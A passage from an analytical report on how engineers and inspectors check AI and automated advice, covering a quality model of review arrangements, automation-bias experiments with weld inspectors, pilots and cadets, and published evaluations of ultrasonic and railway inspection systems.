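In the draft-and-review arrangement, the engineer keeps every issue the AI correctly identified and then looks for the missing 35%. Four factors weaken that search:

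| Factor | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Share of possible failures the engineer can still readily think of after reading the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | Share of effort left for searching, after checking what the draft contains | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Share of the engineer's own extra findings that survive self-doubt | 0.7 |
| Time | Share of the normal time that management still allows | 0.6 |

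The model multiplies these by the engineer's normal ability, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086. The reviewer therefore finds only 8.6% of what the draft left out, and the final quality is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 68%. This is 17 percentage points worse than the engineer does without AI.

In the independent arrangement, three engineers and the AI each analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst merges the results. None of the engineers has seen the draft, so the first three factors disappear. The model gives a weight of 0.3 to issues on which everyone's errors are linked, and assumes all the analysts miss the same 40% of those. They err independently on the rest. The quality is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 88%.

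Siddique's third option confines the AI to auxiliary tasks such as formatting and checking references to standards. Quality is lost only when safety reasoning enters a task that was supposed to be clerical. In the model, this is assumed to happen with a probability of 3% and to affect half the issues, so the quality is 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 84%.

Finally, the engineer can complete an analysis first and then ask the AI what is missing. The AI could find 65% of the 15% that the engineer missed, but reading the engineer's work narrows its search and reduces that 65% by 30%, and the engineer accepts only 70% of its correct suggestions. That gives 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 90%, the highest figure of the four.

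### How far to trust those figures

Siddique calls the inputs illustrative. None comes from measurements of safety engineers, and he asks for controlled studies to measure them. He also argues that the qualitative conclusions hold over a wide range of values, which readers can check by recalculating.

The comparison between draft-and-review and independent analysis is uneven because it uses one reviewer but three analysts. With one analyst, independent analysis scores 84.3% and no longer improves on the 85% baseline for an engineer without AI. With three reviewers, draft-and-review rises from 68% to 73%, still well below independent analysis with a single analyst.

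The AI also contributes little to the 88%. Without it, the same formula gives 87.8% for the three engineers instead of 87.9%, so almost all the gain comes from hiring two more people. The formula also gives 77.5% for one engineer without AI, which contradicts the model's starting figure of 85%. The model lowers the result for the independent arrangement to account for shared blind spots but makes no similar adjustment for the lone engineer.

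Siddique derives a threshold for the AI's ability, above which draft-and-review does no harm, and prints it as 0.74. His own formula gives 0.84:

0.85 × (1 − 0.168 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.836

Here 0.168 is the product of framing, attention and confidence. The difference matters to anyone who uses the threshold as a test. An AI that finds 78% of the issues would pass at 0.74, yet the model predicts a final quality of about 80%, five points below the engineer alone. The corrected figure also makes more sense, because if the reviewer adds almost nothing, the AI has to be nearly as good as the engineer it replaces.

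The model's most delicate assumption is about time. It assumes that a 40% cut in time reduces an engineer's ability by 40%, and it applies this reduction to draft-and-review. Siddique says in the text that time pressure also affects the first stage of the human-first arrangement, but the formula omits this effect. Treating all four arrangements alike, with one engineer in each, changes the ranking.

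| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-review | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| AI for auxiliary tasks only | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 90% | 67% |

Working first and consulting the AI afterwards is clearly best when engineers have the full time, but it does no better than reviewing a draft when they have 40% less. The last column probably overstates the loss, since engineers tend to find the obvious hazards early, and losing the last two days of a week should remove less than 40% of the findings. Still, it suggests that a manager who adopts the human-first arrangement and then shortens the schedule may lose the benefit.

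By contrast, the assumption that reviewers keep every correct AI finding favors draft-and-review. In the human-first arrangement, they keep only 70% of the AI's new suggestions. If reviewers wrongly deleted 10% of a draft's correct entries, draft-and-review would fall to about 61%, which would strengthen Siddique's case against it. The model also ignores false hazards, which take up engineering time and can make real hazards harder to notice.

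If the other values stay the same, draft-and-review overtakes the human-first arrangement once the AI finds about 91% of the issues, because the engineer then misses more issues by rejecting the AI's suggestions than by failing to look beyond its draft.

Whether draft-and-review matches an engineer working alone depends on the share of missing hazards that the reviewer finds. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, the reviewer would have to find 57% of the rest. Siddique assumes 8.6%. An experimenter could measure this share by deleting known hazards from good analyses, giving the analyses to engineers as drafts and counting how many of the deleted hazards they find.

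### When the software is the better judge

Suppose the software is more accurate than the engineer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that the pair can be more accurate than the software alone only if the engineer's overrides are right more often than they are wrong, provided that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. Each correct override removes one of the software's errors and each wrong one adds an error, so the net effect is the difference between the two counts. Being a good engineer in general isn't enough, because only the cases where the engineer overrides the software change the result.

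*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which the software alone does better than the human and software together once the software's information is precise enough.

Campagner and colleagues tested their condition on seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then made a final decision. In four of the studies the software was more accurate than the doctors alone, and the doctors' final decisions were not more accurate than the software in any of those four. Radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% of the time with software that was right 80% of the time. They kept their own answer 440 times when the software disagreed, and were right 202 of those times.

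The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well. The radiologists wrongly kept their own answer 238 times and wrongly deferred to the software only 21 times, and the other three studies show the same imbalance. People mostly erred by rejecting good advice, so telling these doctors to be more sceptical of the software would probably have made their results worse.

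Counting all errors equally can mislead in inspection, though. In the invented example, the engineer who works through the filtered images correctly dismisses about 489 false flags and wrongly dismisses 1.9 real ones. Well over 99% of these overrides are right, so the condition holds easily and overall accuracy rises, but the detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5%. If a missed defect does more harm than about 257 false calls, the organisation would do better to send every flagged place for a second examination than to let this engineer dismiss any.

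The same arithmetic shows how strong the engineer's evidence must be to justify dismissing a flag. Before anyone inspects the part, the odds that a flag is real are 19 to 499. If a missed defect is 499 times as bad as a false call, the engineer should dismiss a flag only when the odds have fallen below 1 to 499. What the engineer sees must therefore be at least 19 times as likely on a sound part as on a defective one. This engineer dismisses 98% of false flags and 10% of real ones, so a dismissal is only 9.8 times as likely on a sound part. A clear view of a paint drip might meet the standard, but "it doesn't look like a crack to me" probably would not.

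Strong reasons often come from outside the software's data. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that people may be able to improve on any learning algorithm when they have information that its training data don't contain. For example, an engineer may know that a lorry hit the girder last week. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

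People also override advice when they have no extra information, and studies in other fields have found both informed and uninformed overrides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. Overrides look much worse in bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average over all the judges would have hidden.

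Always averaging the two estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the right weight for each depends on what the engineer knows. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and that they give the algorithm's estimate the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the software estimates a crack depth of 2 mm and the engineer estimates 4 mm, so that the average is 3 mm. If the engineer knows that the probe was badly calibrated, 3 mm is too low, and the report should say something close to 4 mm. If the engineer has only a hunch and the software has the better record, 3 mm is too high, and the report should stay near 2 mm.

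An organisation will struggle to tell from ordinary records which kind of override its engineers make. The example inspection produces about 491 dismissals, of which only about two are real defects. A supervisor who re-examines a random 50 will find neither about four times in five, and the engineer's judgement will look flawless. Mixing images with known defects in with the flagged ones would reveal the 10% loss much sooner.

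## Experiments with people checking automated advice

Calculations of how well checking works depend on quantities that only experiments can measure, such as how many of an aid's omissions a reviewer finds. Very few researchers have measured these quantities with inspectors. Bertović (2016) came closest in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, by having trainee inspectors check a weld report they believed software had written.

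### A weld report with seven errors

Bertović gave 70 trainees scans, made with electric currents, of seven welds from copper canisters for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel. She also gave them a completed report that listed flaws with their positions and sizes. She told them that an automated aid had produced the report, but she had prepared it herself and planted seven errors. Three real flaws were missing, two had the wrong size, and two entries described flaws that didn't exist. The other 31 entries were correct. After half an hour of training, the trainees compared the report with the scans and corrected whatever they thought was wrong.

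Two trainees changed almost every size, apparently because they had misunderstood the task, and Bertović left them out. These are the averages for the other 68:

| Kind of error | Errors Bertović planted | Planted errors the trainee accepted | Errors left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flaw | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 4.82 |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Total | 7 | 3.79 | 8.35 |

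The average trainee accepted more than half of the planted errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. Their checking still made the report more complete, because they found 42% of the flaws that the aid had supposedly missed and deleted only a few real ones. That rate is far above the 8.6% Siddique assumed for hazards missing from a draft, though a patch on a scan is much easier to look for than a hazard nobody has written down.

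The flaw sizes became less accurate after the trainees checked them. About 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size to a wrong one, and about 11% of the correct sizes ended up wrong. If every error counts equally, the check made the report worse. An inspection manager might still prefer the checked version, because a flaw missing from the report is usually more dangerous than a badly measured one. But these figures suggest that the best arrangement would have been for trainees to look for missing flaws and leave the aid's measurements unchanged.

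Of the 68 trainees, 41 both misused and disused the aid, accepting at least two of its errors and making at least one correct entry wrong. The number of errors trainees accepted had almost no correlation with the number they introduced. A supervisor therefore couldn't have divided the trainees into those who trusted the aid too much and those who trusted it too little, and given the two groups opposite warnings.

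Bertović doubts that distrust caused the disuse. The measuring rule was awkward. Trainees had to include pixels that touched side by side but not those that touched only at a corner, and a spreadsheet calculated the threshold for each flaw from a number they typed in. A mistake at either step would produce a wrong size, even if the trainee trusted the aid.

Recordings of 44 trainees' screens help to explain the misuse. All opened every scan, but only 57% zoomed in on every flaw and 39% measured every flaw, although the instructions required both. Trainees who accepted two or three of the omissions had zoomed in much less often than those who accepted one or none. The link was weaker for wrong sizes and false calls, where trainees who accepted more errors had also zoomed in less but hadn't measured significantly less often. Some may have measured correctly but kept the aid's answer, or failed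 to notice that the two differed. A log showing that an engineer opened the data and ran the measurement is therefore only partial evidence of a check.

Bertović expected a reputation for reliability to make people careless. She told half the trainees that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it wasn't always correct. The two groups rated the aid about equally afterwards, so she concluded that the statement had no further influence and didn't compare their errors. The two statements were similar, and each trainee met the first planted error by the tenth flaw at the latest, which gave them their own evidence about the aid.

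The experiment had no group working without the aid, so it provides limited evidence about automation bias. Trainees who accepted an omission might have overlooked the same flaw on their own. Bertović relies on studies from other fields for that comparison. In a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a fallible aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for people without one. In an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, experienced readers of breast X-rays who used software found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked, or marked in the wrong place, than readers without it. This supports the earlier assumption that people may search unmarked images less carefully.

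### Checking a colleague's report

A company can also add a second inspector. Psychologists have often found that people try less hard when they share a task. Bertović therefore expected both inspectors in a pair to slacken, but found in tests that neither did.

In one experiment, 29 people searched the same 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work after them. They missed about one of the 37 flaws each time. In another experiment, 55 people checked a report by an invented colleague. Bertović told some of them that the colleague had years of experience, but this made no difference. Both groups left the report with fewer missing flaws and fewer false calls, but with as many wrong flaw sizes as before.

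These results are weak evidence that a second inspector stays alert. Participants in the first experiment may have recognised the images the second time. In the second experiment, Bertović had meant to plant nine errors, but a later computer check of the images found 13, so about a third of the colleague's report was wrong. Only five participants thought the colleague had done better than they had. People who keep finding mistakes have much more reason to keep looking than an inspector who has checked a reliable colleague for years.

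Bertović also cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find a flaw another inspector had missed. The survey is old, but an inspector who holds that view won't expect a second search to find much.

### Thirty pilots and a gap between storms

Planning tasks are closer to design work than searching for flaws is, because there are many acceptable answers. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each version of the planning software:

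- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route from point to point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- With the automatic version, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer gave poor advice. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose this route, as did three with the on-request version and one with the sketching version.

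*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a report on the same study, describes this result as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. The ratio compares four pilots with one. If the software's design made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur by chance in about 30% of such experiments.

Another case gives firmer evidence that the design mattered. The computer suggested a reasonable route that passed fairly close to a storm. In each version that offered suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took it. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose the same path, and six gave the storm more room. To choose the next leg, they had enlarged the map at the point where the route turned past the storm, and several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a ready-made route looked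 at it on the national map and thought it was fine. Layton and colleagues admit that they had also overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast when they designed the case.

Of the ten pilots who had the automatic version and accepted the computer's route through the gap between the storms, nine had also worked out an alternative in a different direction. One of them sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. He then went back to the computer's route, with no sign that he had considered how the storms on either side might develop. He said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

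An engineer could make the same mistake with an AI-drafted foundation design by sketching an alternative, dropping it because of one fault and keeping the draft by default. Requiring engineers to consider an alternative wouldn't prevent this unless they also had to test both designs against the same list of possible faults.

Pilots who sketched their own routes tended to choose less efficient ones. On a flight where headwinds made the southern route worse, four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way round the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. The sketcher who flew through the gap found it without a suggestion, choosing one leg at a time and never comparing whole routes.

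### Experiments in which advice helped

Better displays can help people overrule software when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues had workers at an electronics factory make 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. All the workers had advice from an AI model, but some also saw a heat map showing which parts of the product image had influenced the advice. The workers with heat maps performed 7.7 percentage points better. In a parallel experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists with heat maps performed 4.7 points better.

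A heat map shows the worker where to look, and someone who knows the product can often tell at once whether the mark there is a crack or a speck of dust. The map probably helps less with a defect the model missed, because it is then unlikely to highlight the right place.

*A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), by Zhang, Raina and colleagues, reports an experiment in which engineering design teams worked on a problem that changed abruptly partway through. AI advice helped the low-performing teams at first, but it made the high-performing teams worse throughout. A firm that tried such a tool only on its weakest team would get a misleading idea of its effect on the others.

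In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were the better judges, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This fits Campagner and colleagues' condition that overrides must be right more often than wrong.

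Supporters and critics of human review can both cite this result because they make different comparisons. A bridge department that now inspects without software should compare inspectors using software with inspectors alone, and will probably see a gain. A department whose software already outperforms its inspectors should check whether their corrections improve the software's results.

### Whether experts resist bad advice

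Many of these experiments use people who have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) argues that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. In its collection, nine studies found the bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used experts, but on work that wasn't part of their job. The studies of experts doing something close to their own job found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

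The explanation is plausible, because online workers earn more by finishing quickly, while an inspector whose signature goes on the report has other concerns. But the number of studies is small, the groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, and one reference appears twice. The studies also differed in difficulty and in how often the software was wrong, so the review can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of those differences. Small studies that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it.

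Bertović's trainees don't fit this view well. They were learning the trade and knew the purpose of the canisters, but most of them still didn't follow the full checking procedure. They were also beginners at evaluating such data, so their results don't show what experienced inspectors would do. Some evidence about experience comes from a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues. Bertović reports that the more experienced pilots in that study were less likely to notice a problem that the automation had failed to report.

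*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares military cadets with the public. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, which might be wrong, and were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

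When the AI was wrong about the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice round. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may account for the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI.

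The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone guessing has little reason to defend a first answer, so changing it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The researchers' adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this problem, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

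The paper's figure for how often people rejected correct AI advice is probably much too high. It is about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make disuse far more common than misuse. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But they report 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the roughly 1,560 and 524 expected if every easy trial with AI advice were included. The count therefore seems to include people who were right at first and didn't switch because the advice agreed with them. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

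Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. In Bertović's experiment, a similar statement had no visible effect on how trainees rated the aid. The trainees could check the aid against the scans, but the cadets never learned whether the advice was right and had little besides the description to judge it by. An engineer who can't easily verify a tool's output will probably, like the cadets, depend more on what the supplier says about testing.

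### Remedies that experimenters have tried

The easiest remedy for automation bias is to warn people that the aid can be wrong, but this seems to do little. All of Bertović's trainees had heard that the aid could be wrong, and their training had covered what to do if it was. She cites earlier experiments in which telling people about possible failures also did not reduce automation bias enough.

People check an automated aid more carefully if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been warned about them, but only for the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that this might happen. Those who had seen the misses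 later checked the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer of the faults that the aid missed. However, they were no better at checking its diagnoses and accepted wrong ones as often as the others.

For weld inspection, this suggests that trainers should show inspectors examples of every kind of error the software makes, including wrong sizes and false calls as well as missed flaws. Somebody has to collect those examples and update them when a new version of the software makes different errors. The experiment had only 24 participants, which makes it a weak basis for designing a national training scheme.

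Bertović's data contain a hint of the same effect. Trainees who caught their first error among the first seven flaws accepted 2.9 of the seven planted errors on average, while those who caught it later accepted 4.1. She suggests that an early failure lowers trust in the aid. But the comparison is partly circular, since people who are good at finding errors tend to find the first one sooner and accept fewer overall.

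Organisations often rely on accountability, for example by requiring a signature. In experiments that Bertović reviews, making people accountable affected how students worked with an automated aid but not how professional pilots did. The researchers thought that pilots might already feel responsible. If engineers resemble pilots, another signature box would do little to improve the check, though it may still matter for legal reasons.

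Ziadeh and Knoche report more promising results from asking people to form a view before they see the software's answer. They cite studies in which people relied more on the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and judged more accurately when they used it to test a view they already held. This evidence is second-hand and comes from other fields, and Ziadeh and Knoche don't say how large the effect is. It is consistent with Siddique's model, in which engineers with enough time do best when they work first and consult the AI afterwards.

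In one version of the flight-planning software, the computer responds to the pilot's own plan. Pilots sketched a route and saw its fuel use, arrival time and turbulence, but the computer didn't suggest an alternative. These pilots kept farther from storms but often missed the most efficient route. Designers could try to keep both advantages by showing the computer's alternative only after the pilot has sketched a route. The pilot would then have examined the weather along the route and could also see a shorter one. Layton and colleagues didn't test that order, and it would require pilots to do the full planning work every time, including on the many flights where the computer's first suggestion was good.

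Extra work can also discourage people from rejecting advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a trial in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Those who had to supply the correct label whenever they rejected one were less likely to revise the AI's suggestions. Sceptics of AI did better than enthusiasts because they overlooked fewer of its errors. If the extra work puts reviewers off, the paper recommends having one group only judge whether suggestions are right and another correct those that aren't.

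Many engineering tools make advice easier to accept than to reject. If an inspector can accept the software's mark with one click but has to measure the flaw again and write a paragraph to reject it, accepting is the easy choice late in a shift. A designer could require a short reason for either decision, or let the inspector reject a mark at once and pass it to a colleague for measurement. Either change would take staff time, and nobody has yet shown in an inspection office that either leads to fewer accepted errors.

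Hiring sceptics may not help either. The annotation trial links scepticism to accuracy in only one task, and sceptics using very good software might reject more of its correct findings. In the nine-country experiment, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A half-day introduction to AI could therefore make some engineers more trusting, though a comparison between different people can't show how a course would affect any one of them.

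### Two hours against two years

Experimenters plant many errors because they need something to count. Bertović's trainees encountered seven errors in 38 entries, a rate of 18%. They encountered three omissions in seven scans. In the hypothetical inspection, the model misses only one defect in 10,000 images, and the inspector might never learn of it.

This difference probably means that the experiments underestimate misuse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. As inspection software improves, its users get less practice at catching its mistakes, and experiments with frequently wrong aids become less useful for predicting their behaviour. Bertović recommends that future studies spread the flaws over more images, delay the aid's first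 failure and perhaps include only one failure. A study with only one failure would need far more participants, because each would provide a single result.

Other features of the experiments may make people look worse than they are. The trainees used unfamiliar software on an unfamiliar component. They couldn't ask a colleague or look up last year's scan, and they knew that the result wouldn't affect any real canister. Experienced inspectors would probably have made fewer of the measuring mistakes that account for most of the errors in the trainees' final reports.

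Inspectors also behave differently when they think someone is judging them. Bertović describes a study in which highly experienced inspectors took hours over an area they would normally have finished much sooner. They told the researchers they feared the consequences if their superiors saw the results. After the researchers promised anonymity, the inspectors worked roughly as they did in practice. Bertović kept her own experiments anonymous for that reason, but this removed the personal responsibility that comes with signing a real report. A trial will therefore struggle to reproduce both an inspector's normal pace and the normal consequences of a mistake.

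None of these experiments followed anyone for months, so they can't show how carefully an inspector checks after a year in which the software has made no visible mistakes, or whether someone who has stopped searching unmarked scans can still find a flaw without help. The remedies have not been tested over long periods either. Bahner and colleagues showed that a simulated failure during training makes people more careful soon afterwards, but in a working plant the next real failure may come two years later.

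## Tests and records of inspection systems in use

Some inspection systems have been in service for years, long enough to show how engineers check software after it has made thousands of correct flags, but few owners publish anything about this. The figures that owners and testers do publish measure different things, although people tend to call them all accuracy. Some count the flaws a model finds in test pieces, where the testers already know what flaws are present. Few count what the model and the engineer find together, although more should. Operators mostly publish results in service, such as faults repaired and train delays avoided.

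### A commercial model on nuclear welds

In 2025, Elen and colleagues evaluated Box, a commercial product from TrueFlaw, for the US nuclear regulator. The software searches for flaws in ultrasonic scans of welds that join pipes and nozzles of different metals. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory scanned its own mock-ups of such welds, most of which contained cracks produced by repeated heating. The conditions suited the software, since the laboratory collected the scans by the same procedure that TrueFlaw had used for its training data and left out cast stainless steel because no applicable procedure existed. A senior inspector then compared each of the software's flags with the known flaws.

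The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. With so few flaws, the 95% bounds on the detection rate run from 81% to 99%. Precision was 0.44, which implies about 47 false calls alongside the 37 correct flags. Neither number includes repeated flags on the same flaw or flags with no size.

The testers also report an accuracy of 0.42, which isn't comparable with the 92.1% of the Michigan model that labels bridge parts. Accuracy normally includes the sound areas that a model correctly leaves unflagged, but Elen and colleagues didn't count those, because Box draws marks on a scan and doesn't classify each region. Their figure is roughly the 37 correct flags divided by the total of correct flags, false calls and misses.

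Their "false call probability" of 44% is more confusing. They define it as the likelihood that flaws "will be incorrectly identified within the inspection", which is ambiguous. If it means the share of reported flaws that are false, it should be 56%, because the precision is 0.44. In nuclear inspection the term usually means the share of sound regions in which an inspector reports a flaw, which can't be calculated without a count of the sound regions. The 44% might be false calls divided by all flags, including about 23 that were repeated or had no size, or it might be the precision repeated under another name. A plant should use the precision to estimate how many flags its analysts would have to dismiss, and should expect it to be lower in service, where flaws are much rarer than in mock-ups.

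TrueFlaw supplied a newer version in mid-2025 that found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen also reports this in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, but neither account gives the number of false calls. Even a perfect score on 40 flaws is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. No analysts worked with the software in these tests, so we don't know how the extra false calls would affect them. The inspector who graded the flags already knew where the flaws were.

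### A score of 73% without finding a crack

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a partner in the same project, trained its own models to classify ultrasonic images as flawed or sound. It trained one on a steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 10 cm long, and tested it on a section of pipe with three real cracks. The test set had 480 images, 128 of which showed part of a crack. The model classified all 480 as sound, so its accuracy was 73% even though it missed every crack.

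On another pipe section, the same kind of model, trained on the same plate, found 262 of 270 flawed images and made no false calls. Training on saw cuts can therefore help a model find cracks. The three cracks it missed were harder: one was small, one lay along an edge and one was inside the weld. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, had reached a similar conclusion in the earlier phase of this work. Models trained on saw cuts could recognise other flaws well unless something complicated the inspection, such as having to inspect through a weld.

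Sun and colleagues also point out that human analysts have difficulty with small flaws near welds, so the model and the analyst may miss the same flaws. A plant would learn more from a test that reported separate detection rates for small cracks, edge cracks and cracks inside the weld, each measured for the model, the analysts and the two together.

A different Oak Ridge model, which looked for anything unusual, had the opposite problem. On the second pipe section, it flagged 268 of the 269 flawed images but also 183 of the 327 sound ones.

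### Sending people only the disagreements

In *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of dividing the work between people and machines. Their team at the University of Strathclyde worked with Spirit AeroSystems, which made two carbon-fibre panels of the kind used in aircraft. The panels contained 36 small plastic inserts that imitated defects. A robot rolled an ultrasonic probe over the panels, and three models analysed the data in different ways.

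| What the model examines | Defects missed, of 36 | False calls | Time for the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-on slices through the panel | 3 | 7 | 2.3 and 2.3 seconds |
| A view from above | 0 | 4 | 0.2 and 0.6 seconds |
| The full three-dimensional data | 0 | 9 | 3.7 and 6.3 minutes |

In the most cautious arrangement, an operator reads all the data with the models' marks as suggestions. In the next most cautious, the two fast models work separately. If both mark the same place, the system accepts it as a defect, and if only one does, a person decides. Both models marked 33 of the 36 defects, and only one model marked each of 14 other places, three of which were real defects. The person therefore examines 14 places instead of two whole panels.

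Tunukovic and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop, but 33 defects enter the result without anyone's approval, and nobody looks at a place that neither model marked. They also didn't have anyone review the 14 places, so their figure of zero missed defects assumes that the operator would recognise all three real defects among them. That assumption may not hold, since Bertović's trainees accepted more than half of the errors in a weld report.

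In the last arrangement, the slow model replaced the person. It confirmed the three real defects and rejected the 11 false calls, so the system made no errors. It took 94 seconds for one panel and 57 for the other. This is a good result, but the test included only 36 defects, so even with no misses the true miss rate could be as high as 8%. The defects were also inserts of known size and shape, and the researchers list natural defects, such as porosity (tiny bubbles in the material), as future work.

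The three-model system's advantage over a single model is smaller than the paper's headline figure of 17.2%. That figure is the gain in F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision and equals 1 for a perfect result, over the worst single-model score on either panel, 0.828. The model that uses the view from above scored 0.96 and 0.92 on the two panels by itself. It found all 36 defects with four false calls, so an engineer could have checked its 40 flags and personally approved every defect in the report. Combining the models saves the engineer 26 checks here but leaves most of the defects unreviewed.

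The time saving is also uncertain, because the researchers timed the software but not a person. They estimate that manual analysis takes about 40 minutes, plus an hour or more if there are defects. The 40 minutes can only be a rough guide, because they give the same figure for the wing cover of a midsize airliner and for a part about twice the size of their panels, which are less than a metre long.

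### Cameras under British trains

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway track, runs five trains with cameras underneath that photograph the track every 0.8 mm. Software looks for faults such as missing fasteners and loose rail clamps. According to Network Rail's *How cutting-edge track technology is reducing delays for passengers*, an inspection team in Derby reviews the possible defects, and local track managers receive only those the team confirms, which makes this a filter arrangement.

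In 2021 the trains covered 75% of plain line, meaning track without switches and crossings, and looked for a small number of fault types. Evans, then the company's head of track, reports both limits in *Automation of infrastructure inspection & maintenance in Network Rail*. The 75% figure measures where the trains go, not what share of faults they detect.

*Technology Adoption in Network Rail* (2023), a review by the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has the best published numbers on the reviewers' workload. The system reported more than 130,000 rail clamps a year as possibly damaged, and nearly half of these reports were false alarms caused by debris. Network Rail then added a deep-learning model to remove false reports before they reached an examiner. The inspectors who helped test it had hoped for an 85% reduction and got 95–98%. Network Rail cut its team of examiners by six.

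If half of the 130,000 reports a year were false, the new model removes over 60,000 false reports and leaves between 1,300 and 3,250. Precision rises from about 50% to at least 95%. The model could also remove reports of real damage. If it wrongly dismissed 1% of the genuine reports, about 650 damaged clamps a year would go unseen. The Office of Rail and Road reports that the trial kept detection at the same level and that the local routes "got the same results", but its account relies on an interview with the manager responsible for data collection and gives no miss rate.

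Network Rail could estimate the miss rate by having examiners review a random sample of the dismissed reports and a smaller sample of track that the software never flagged. The extra reviews would offset some of the work saved, but without them the company has much weaker evidence of what the model misses than of how much work it saves.

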